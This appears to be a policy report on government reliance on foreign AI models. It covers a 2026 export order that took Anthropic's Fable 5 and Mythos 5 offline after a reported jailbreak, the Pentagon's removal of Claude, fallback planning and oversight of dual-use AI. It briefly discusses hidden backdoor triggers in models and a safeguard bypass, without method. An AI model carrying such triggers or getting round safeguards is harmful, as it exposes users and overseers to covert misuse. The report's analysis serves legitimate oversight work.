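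There is no public evidence that any government has ordered a developer to plant such a trigger. That would be a drastic step, and a government could apply pressure much more easily through an export order or a stricter classifier. For most civilian work the risk is small enough to accept, because people can notice and correct a bad letter or a wrong summary.

A clean test record does not justify letting a model act alone in targeting or in writing software that runs a power grid. The safeguard has to apply to each output. In targeting, the rule that a named commander approves each strike already does this. For software, an engineer can run every program through an ordinary security scanner, whichever model wrote it. The Tibetan control system in CrowdStrike's example would have been safer with such a scanner, even if nobody had ever discovered the trigger.

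## Preparing for the sudden loss or restriction of a model

A buyer that finds its model changed can usually keep working while it decides what to do. Customers of Anthropic's two newest models could not do so in June 2026, when both went offline on a Friday night for about 18 days. The Pentagon had much more time to remove Claude from its systems, and the work still took over seven months. A government that relies on a foreign model should prepare for a withdrawal as abrupt as the one in June, and it can use the Pentagon's experience to estimate how much work a replacement involves.

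### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials did not object. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning.

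Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The export order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, whose legal basis is still disputed. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. (3 a.m. on Saturday in London).

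David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the next day. According to his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks found the refusal inconsistent because Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

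In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the wider risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never mentioned this when they discussed the bypass.

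Anthropic called the bypass narrow. The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

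The public evidence on how serious this bypass was favours Anthropic, which named the models it had tested, while the government has not published its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve such letters. Still, officials had a working bypass and suspected that China had access to the stronger model, which gave them a fair argument for stopping the service before settling the technical dispute.

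The order did the most harm to customers who had no part in the dispute. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses that had built the models into their daily work were interrupted mid-task, and that allied users had no contractual remedy. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer that had already tested an older Claude model on its own work could have switched to it that night.

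### What came back

Nobody outside the talks could tell how long the outage would last. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought that might be impossible, so a ministry following the news in mid-June could reasonably have expected to wait many months.

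The government settled for much less, and on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

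Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own service. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect each platform. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to widen its international partners' access to Mythos 5. The outage may therefore have lasted longer than 18 days for some customers.

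Fable 5 came back with the new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to reduce these extra refusals but gave no figure for them. In its own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were also that strong, it is harder to see why the order was necessary.

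Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and set aside computing power and research teams for joint work. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote a letter in which Lutnick reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. A foreign ministry could therefore lose the model again because Anthropic and the US government disagree about commitments that the ministry has never seen in full.

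Foreign customers had no part in negotiating these changes. They got the new classifier along with everyone else, and nobody asked them how many false refusals they would accept in exchange for blocking the bypass. An allied cyber agency whose staff debug software all day probably encountered more false refusals than most American users did. On 1 July it could accept the altered product or look for another one.

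A model's restrictions can also tighten suddenly without a government order. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures against the most serious bypasses as soon as it confirms them. This is sensible, but a ministry could find that its model refuses tasks it did the day before. A continuity plan needs to cover that as well as a complete shutdown.

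### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth broke with Anthropic on 27 February over its two bans, he allowed six months to remove Claude. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, and set the same limit for contractors' defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. Exemptions were limited to mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

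The armed forces kept using Claude, as the six-month phase-out allowed. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US command for the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model.

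Much of the work of replacing Claude lay in the systems built around it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir had to replace the model in its Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of the software because it contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Military developers expected to lose the agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data, and one official said staff had gone back to searching some datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

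Some staff delayed the work because they were still using Claude or expected the dispute to end. Their reluctance was understandable, but an agency that counts on a settlement may have no replacement ready by the deadline.

Accounts differ on how the removal ended. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said staff had used Claude as recently as the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and described it as deeply embedded in Maven. A week later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement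 had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to call the change smooth, and most of the people who contradicted them were anonymous. The dates are clearer. The Pentagon announced the end of its use of Claude 220 days after Hegseth ordered it, more than a month past the deadline but much sooner than Saunders had estimated. Few ministries could match that speed. The Pentagon had a huge budget, new contracts with several of Anthropic's competitors and a supplier that kept the old model running during the move.

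In the first week of the ban, Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, expected little disruption because none of its work depended on a single model supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

Some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. Their officers may have had one model replaced by another in a system they use every day, without any decision by their own governments.

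### Ranking services by how long they can wait

A continuity plan starts with a list of everything that depends on the model, including products that other companies have built on it. The Pentagon did not order its contractors to report their reliance on Claude until after the ban. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises contractors, said most would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026). A ministry should ask its suppliers about their reliance on a model before anything goes wrong, while they have time to check.

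Officials can then rank services by how long each could stop before someone suffers serious harm. This ranking often differs from the ministry's own view of which services matter most. A minister's briefing system may have powerful users who could manage without it for a month, while a little-known tool that spots urgent benefit claims might be needed again within days.

| Service | Longest tolerable gap | What takes over | If the fallback also fails |
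|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts about attacks on government networks | 1 hour | Older model, already running | Analysts review only the most serious alerts |
| Emergency benefit claims | 1 day | Open-weight model on government machines | Staff make a flat provisional payment |
| Routine benefit claims | 1 week | The same open-weight model, with spare capacity | Claims wait in order of hardship |
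| Translating published guidance | 1 month | Any approved model | Human translators handle urgent pages |

The ranking can change with the time of year. A tax authority could lose its model for two weeks in a quiet month with little trouble, but not in the week when returns are due. The plan should also name a duty officer who can order the switch without calling a meeting, since the June outage began in the middle of the night for most of Europe.

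### A fallback model under different legal control

A fallback model is a second model, tested in advance, that takes over when the first is lost or changed. An older model from the same developer is the easiest to arrange, because prompts and software usually need few changes. This kind of fallback would have worked in June. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Older and less capable models therefore seem less likely to attract an order, though no published rule defines the bar.

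GPT-5.6, the newest model from another American company, would have been a poor substitute for buyers of Fable 5 because OpenAI was limiting it to vetted partners at the government's request.

An urgent service should therefore have two fallbacks. An older hosted model can take over within minutes, and an open-weight model on the government's own machines can keep working if an order covers everything an American company supplies. Officials should record both fallbacks in the exposure register.

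The computing power has to be available before the emergency. When a popular model disappears, thousands of customers look for a substitute on the same day, and rented machines may sell out or become very expensive. A ministry can reserve capacity or arrange to take over machines that normally do less urgent work, such as overnight analysis of tax records.

The fallback model should pass the same tests as the main model. If it is open-weight, the agency has to install its own classifiers and other controls beforehand. Software can switch to the fallback automatically for low-risk work such as drafting letters. If the output could lead to a refused benefit or a military strike, a person should first confirm that the fallback is approved for that use.

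### Keeping prompts, data and agents portable

The rebuilding of Maven shows why an agency should keep its own copy of every prompt, setting and workflow outside the supplier's product. Because wording that works well with Claude may work badly with another model, each workflow also needs a plain description of what it has to achieve and a set of past cases with the correct answers. A programmer who has never seen the workflow can then adapt it to a new model and check the result.

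Agents that staff build for themselves are easy to overlook. An analyst may spend weeks building one that sorts shipping records, and nobody else will know how it works. The agency should require staff to register any agent that colleagues rely on and save its instructions in a shared place. This takes an hour or so, and staff will resent it less if the register also helps them find agents others have built.

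Work in progress needs protection too. If a model stops halfway through processing a claim, the software may have updated one record but not another. The software should save its progress after each step and mark the case as unfinished, so that the fallback system doesn't pay the same person twice.

### Working without any model

Both models may fail, or the fallback may not be good enough for some cases. The agency then needs a degraded mode, a reduced service that staff can run with ordinary software. A benefits office might continue existing payments at last month's rate, make provisional payments to new claimants in hardship and postpone routine reviews. Some of this may need legal authority, particularly if a statute sets a deadline for decisions. Officials should ask the legislature in advance for a time-limited power to do this, because it might not be sitting when the models fail.

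Agencies also need staff who can do the work without the model. If a model has drafted every decision letter for three years, new staff may never have written one. Having each caseworker handle a few files a month from start to finish without the model would maintain the skill but slow the work slightly.

A restriction calls for a narrower response than a shutdown does. If the model starts refusing software work but still writes good letters, the agency can send only the software work to the fallback. The plan should set the trigger for switching in advance, for example a doubling of refusals on legitimate requests over two days, because otherwise each team will improvise its own workaround. Some staff will be tempted to paste official files into their personal chatbot accounts. A clear ban will reduce this, but not as much as providing an approved alternative that works.

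### What an 18-day outage would cost

Suppose a benefits agency handles 40,000 cases a day, every day of the week, and a hosted model completes 70% of them. Staff do the other 12,000. If the model disappears for 18 days, the outage affects

40,000 × 0.70 × 18 = 504,000 cases.

A fallback that can handle 85% of these would complete 428,400 and leave 75,600 for staff.

A backlog lasts much longer than the outage that causes it. If overtime lets staff complete an extra 1,200 cases a day once the model returns, they would need 63 days to clear 75,600 cases and 420 days to clear 504,000. With the larger backlog, some claimants would still be waiting more than a year after the model returned.

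Now suppose that standby costs $3 million a year and that a full outage with no fallback costs $20 million. If the cost of an outage is proportional to the number of cases left undone, the fallback saves 85% of it, or $17 million. Standby pays for itself when the yearly chance of an outage is greater than

3 ÷ 17 ≈ 18%,

or roughly one outage every six years.

| Standby cost per year | Cost of a full outage | Yearly chance above which standby pays |
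|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | about 6% |
| $3 million | $20 million | about 18% |
| $5 million | $20 million | about 29% |
| $3 million | $60 million | about 6% |

Nobody can estimate the real chance well from a single worldwide withdrawal, but it is probably higher for the newest American models than for older ones. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the government's review process. Standby also covers other events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a new version that fails the agency's tests, and their chances count towards the 18%.

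The agency should also be careful with the $20 million estimate. A budget office will count overtime and temporary staff, but it may leave out harm to claimants, such as falling behind on rent because a payment is late. If including that harm triples the total, standby is worth buying even when the yearly chance of a loss or restriction is only 6%. But the fallback may make more mistakes than the main model. One extra error in every hundred cases would mean nearly 4,300 more wrong decisions over the 18 days, and correcting them would cost money.

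Eighteen days is also an uncertain figure for planning, because a future cutoff could last longer. In June, American customers lost the models too, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Reuters reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer American companies would then have a reason to press for a quick end to it.

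### Timed drills

The example assumes that the fallback takes over at once. If the switch takes two days, the backlog grows by 47,600 cases, from 75,600 to 123,200. The agency can find out how long its own switch takes only by turning off the main model and timing the changeover.

The first drill can use copies of old cases, so that mistakes harm nobody. Later drills should move a small share of live work to the fallback and then, perhaps once a year, all of it for a day. At least one drill should begin without warning on a Friday evening. Officials should record how long it takes to complete the first correct case, how long it takes to reach normal volume, and what share of cases the fallback can't handle. They should also record who had the necessary passwords, since a plan can easily fail if only one person can open the reserve account and that person can't be reached.

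The drill should include the decisions that follow a long outage. For example, managers might have to choose on the third day whether to extend deadlines, and after two weeks whether to switch suppliers permanently. Fixed dates for these decisions help because the news will be misleading. In mid-June, news reports suggested that Fable 5 might not return for a long time, and some Pentagon staff spent the spring expecting a settlement that never came.

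The drill should also practise restoring the main model. A customer that reconnected its software to Fable 5 on 1 July would have put a new classifier into service without testing it. An agency would be safer treating the returning model as a new version, running the full test set and comparing the results with the last accepted ones. It can then send the model 5% of cases for a few days before restoring the rest. It should keep the fallback running for at least another month, because the government could issue another order.

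## Overseeing AI that moves between civilian and military users

Contracts, tests and drills all depend on officials knowing who is using a tool and for what, and they stop knowing this when one part of a government lends the tool to another. Suppose a welfare ministry has approved a model that flags benefit claims that don't match other records, and the security service asks to run it on bank and travel data. The software is identical, and the licence may already cover the whole government. But the ministry's approval relied on rules about data protection, human review and appeals, and few of those may bind the security service.

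### How a tool leaves its civilian rules

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, if a police force or an aid agency borrows an army's system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the borrower has to make the system comply. The Act doesn't apply to an army's use of a borrowed civilian system.

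In the welfare example, the supplier would still have duties under the Act because it sells to civilian customers, and the security service would benefit from the technical documentation. But the service would be exempt from the Act's duties on public bodies that use high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee the model, keeping logs and assessing its effect on fundamental rights. The drafters had little choice about this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so only national law can impose similar duties on the service.

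The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which countries outside Europe can also join, excludes national defence. Article 3 also lets a government decline to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as they respect human rights law and democratic institutions. An intelligence service is thus bound by human rights law but can avoid the convention's rules on documentation, complaints and oversight. The explanatory report says the convention covers a dual-use system to the extent that it serves other purposes, so a welfare ministry's use would still be covered.

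In the United States, the rules depend on the type of computer system. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to contest decisions. Most agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, which are legally defined to include those used for intelligence work, weapons and military command, but not routine administration such as payroll. An army pay office therefore has to follow these rules, while an army intelligence analyst can use the same model without them.

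The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the policy for that analyst. Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, along with guidance that had banned some uses and set minimum checks for other risky ones. Officials had until 3 September to write a replacement policy for national security systems, which should "maximize consistency" with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". They also had to issue a classified annex. How far the two sets of rules differ now depends mostly on what those officials thought appropriate, and outsiders can't read the annex.

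*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. That seems a little harsh, because Memorandum 11 orders testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. But the memorandum's privacy protections refer to American citizens, and like most presidential memoranda, it gives no one a right to sue.

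Memorandum 11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Dependent states would like the same protection. A foreign ministry could copy this requirement almost word for word, but it would have to add friendly governments to the companies and adversaries it covers.

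The memorandum's enforcement rule provides weaker oversight. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. The agency head reports each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress. Lau and colleagues write that the National Security Agency reportedly kept its access to Claude Mythos under an earlier waiver.

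A single rule for civilian and security users would close the gap in principle. The US Department of Homeland Security has one, which also covers its intelligence staff and forbids relying on AI alone to arrest someone or refuse a benefit. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised version lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses". The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy, but still has a lot of discretion for one official and is also responsible for promoting AI in the department.

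### Weapons rules and the work that comes before a strike

The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 sets stricter approval rules for autonomous weapons than most military AI faces. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that three senior officials must normally approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. The directive requires human judgment, but a commander can exercise it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates without a person controlling each shot.

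Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. It has no specific testing rules for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators may know about a change that hasn't been announced.

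A language model that ranks targets for a human officer isn't a weapon, and the directive mostly doesn't cover it. Rosen points out that armed forces already use decision-support and target-generation systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither policy nor law yet adequately addresses the harm to civilians. General dual-use models are most likely to enter military work as decision support, because they need no new hardware and the first tasks resemble office work.

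Britain's defence ministry has a broader policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), published in November 2024. It covers AI across the department, from planning to disposal, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. Each part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and teams have to assess ethical risks and keep evidence that a system is dependable. JSP 936 suits dual-use tools better than the American directive does, but it is also an internal policy, which the ministry can rewrite without a vote in Parliament, and it stops applying to a tool once the ministry passes it to a civilian department.

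### Who can check what

Several bodies can examine AI that moves between users, but each sees a different part of it.

| Body | Access | Powers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying department | Contracts, test results, user logs | Refuse approval, suspend use, end the contract | Its staff usually want the project to succeed |
| National auditor | Files and staff across government, less freely in intelligence agencies | Publish findings, recommend changes | Arrives late and can't impose its recommendations |
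| Data protection authority | Records of how civilian bodies use personal data | Order changes, stop processing, sometimes fine | National security exemptions |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties | Stop an unlawful use, award damages | People affected by secret systems rarely find out |
| Legislators with security clearance | Classified documents and briefings | Question ministers, withhold money, change the law | Little technical help, and they see mostly what the government gives them |
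| Technical institute | Models that developers or departments submit | Test and advise | Usually can't demand a model or block its use |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, showed in October 2026 how an auditor can find gaps in AI oversight. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements didn't follow the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps staff apply those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

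The audit covered ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and relied on officials' accounts of their own work, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common these failings are across the Pentagon. But some project teams had no answer to a basic question, and the department could have found this out by asking them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

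Data protection authorities lose much of their power over a tool when it passes from a civilian user to a security user. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption. Anyone the certificate directly affects can appeal to a tribunal, if they know about it. In the welfare example, the authority could still ask the ministry why it handed over claimants' records, which may be its best chance to intervene.

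Secrecy also makes it hard for people to challenge governments in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to be watching them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal partly avoids this problem because it can inspect secret evidence itself, though the complainant doesn't see it.

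A tool that moves between civilian and military users can also end up with no committee clearly responsible for overseeing it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material but mostly can't examine operations that are still under way, and other committees oversee the welfare and defence ministries. In Washington, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised more oversight, including of federal agencies' AI surveillance tools. A new cross-party caucus in the House also plans to look into AI failures and inform Congress about them.

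Technical institutes could give all these bodies the expertise they lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, mostly test models by agreement with developers, so they know a lot about the models but much less about how a particular army unit uses them. An auditor and an institute would be much stronger working together than alone.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has been building its oversight of military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't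 require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The 2026 act also orders a Pentagon team to produce a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. That threshold would exclude a model that helps thirty analysts choose targets, but not a widely used office chatbot.

On 5 December 2026, it was still unknown what the final 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would add. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By 3 December, negotiators had cleared three bills on chip exports for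 inclusion but had not released the combined text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

The two drafts differ a good deal on oversight. The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires procedures that identify which commander authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The Senate committee's draft would write much of directive 3000.09 into statute. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its main requirements are that operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, the system must record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon must collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

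The Senate draft is the better model for a foreign legislator, mostly because it would create records that an auditor could examine. But it doesn't settle what happens to the directive's waivers, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills. The testing office that would check these weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Both drafts deal mainly with military systems, so neither would do much about a civilian tool that comes to be used for intelligence work.

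Both drafts also include a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee published its version alongside a framework for deploying new models rapidly. The programme and the framework could conflict, because a unit that must deploy a new model within weeks will have little time to work out what went wrong with the last one.

### A procedure to argue over

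A government could manage how AI moves between civilian and military users with a short set of rules for every department, including the armed forces and intelligence services.

Before using an AI tool, a department must enter it in a common register, with its user, purpose, data, model version, host and safety features. The tool needs new approval when another body starts to use it, when its purpose or data changes, or when its output begins to inform a more serious decision. Each entry must name one official who is responsible for the tool's safety features and may suspend its use. Every three months, that official must report any waivers, any changes to the safety features, and any requests that the tool wrongly refused or answered. Details that would harm national security if published must go into a classified annex, which cleared legislators and the national auditor may read in full.

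In the welfare example, the security service's request would trigger fresh approval on several grounds. Reviewers could reuse the ministry's evidence that the model compares documents accurately, but would need new tests on travel data. These should measure in particular how often the model confuses people with similar names, since a false match might now lead to surveillance instead of a letter. The ministry had also installed a classifier to stop staff looking up named individuals, which the service would want removed, perhaps with good reason. The register would record who removed the classifier, for which users and under what legal authority, and the ministry's copy of the model would keep it.

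Some of this oversight already exists. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires Pentagon software teams to record which AI models and versions they use. Any AI service they use for proprietary software must let designated authorities audit and monitor that use. A civilian agency, such as a welfare ministry, could probably keep similar records for its chatbots.

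The register shouldn't exclude tools with few users, for the reason the 500-user threshold shows. It could instead let departments enter low-risk tools, such as spelling checkers, with a single line. Fresh approval depends on staff reporting that a use has changed, and many won't notice. Comparing user accounts with the register every month would catch some of these cases, since security service staff have no obvious reason to use a welfare tool.

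The named official needs staff and should sit outside the team that wants the tool. Otherwise the post will end up like the Pentagon's responsible AI division. The official shouldn't be able to waive a prohibition alone. A minister could waive one for a fixed period, but would have to notify the cleared legislators within 30 days and again if the waiver is extended.

Reports of refusals are as useful as reports of harmful answers. They would have given the Pentagon and Anthropic some shared facts in their dispute over whether Claude might refuse a lawful military task. They would also give a government early warning of a change ordered by the developer's own state, especially if refusals rose in several departments in the same week.

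### Delay, secrecy and command

Armed forces will object most strongly to the delay. Hegseth argued their case in a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. This is reasonable, because a base commander under drone attack can't wait three months for a committee.

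The same memo requires approvers to reuse earlier test results, issue temporary approvals when the risk looks manageable, and finish legal reviews within ten days. It forbids repeating a safety review only when the system and its use are the same and no material change has created new risk. A tool that moves from benefit claims to surveillance has a new use, so the memo would allow a fresh review. A government could adopt the ten-day limit for most such moves and let the tool run on a temporary approval in an emergency.

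Some delay would remain, and reporting requirements accumulate. The July drafts of the 2027 defence bill included a proposal to drop about 40 existing ones, according to Field. A quarterly report that nobody reads should also be dropped, which is a reason to keep each one to a page or two.

Intelligence services will worry, with reason, that a spy could learn exactly what they can do from a complete register, since it would be a valuable target. Each service could hold its own classified annex and let legislators read it on the premises, while the common register shows only that an entry exists. The report can give the number of refusals in each broad category without including the requests. Legislators can't discuss what they read in the annexes with outside experts, so they need their own cleared technical staff. The American rule on weapons waivers suggests that splitting the information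 this way can work, because the Pentagon has to put the basic facts in an unclassified notice.

The objection about command is harder to answer. If an official in the capital can suspend a model, a commander may lose it in the middle of an operation, which is the same problem the government feared from the developer. The rules can partly separate the two roles by having the official decide whether a tool is fit for a kind of task and the commander decide what to do in a particular operation. During an operation, the official should warn the commander of a fault, but only the defence minister or chief of defence should be able to order a suspension. There is still a real risk that a commander keeps using a faulty tool. Most armed forces already accept a similar risk with vehicles and aircraft, and they investigate afterwards.

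New military commands may further complicate oversight. Hegseth has ordered work on an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command with its own operational test authority. A command that buys, tests and uses the same systems would be checking its own work. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress looked doubtful in early December.

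### Auditors under the White House Accord

All these bodies work inside the buyer's government and see little of what happens at the developer. Outside auditors might help with that. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

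Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The first audits could therefore begin before there are agreed standards for passing them.

Foreign investors already trust American auditors to check the accounts of American companies, even though each company pays its own auditor. They can do this because the accounting standards are public, a regulator inspects the auditors' work, and shareholders can sometimes sue when an audit goes badly wrong. AI auditing has few of these safeguards so far. A draft bill from June would at least make audits compulsory for the largest developers, twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

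Even a very good audit might not tell a foreign ministry what it needs to know. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had carefully trained the cybersecurity classifier it added to Fable 5 in June, tested it and kept proper records. But a Dutch army cyber unit would want to know how much of its legitimate work the classifier blocks, and whether the US government had insisted on it. An auditor applying American standards would have no particular reason to check either point, and if the US government had ordered the change, the auditor would probably treat obeying the order as good compliance.

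Secrecy orders could bind an American auditor too. A second auditor from an allied country would be freer to speak but might see less, because under the deemed-export rules, showing controlled details of a model to a foreign national could require a US licence. The US government could therefore decide which allied auditors get access and what they see.

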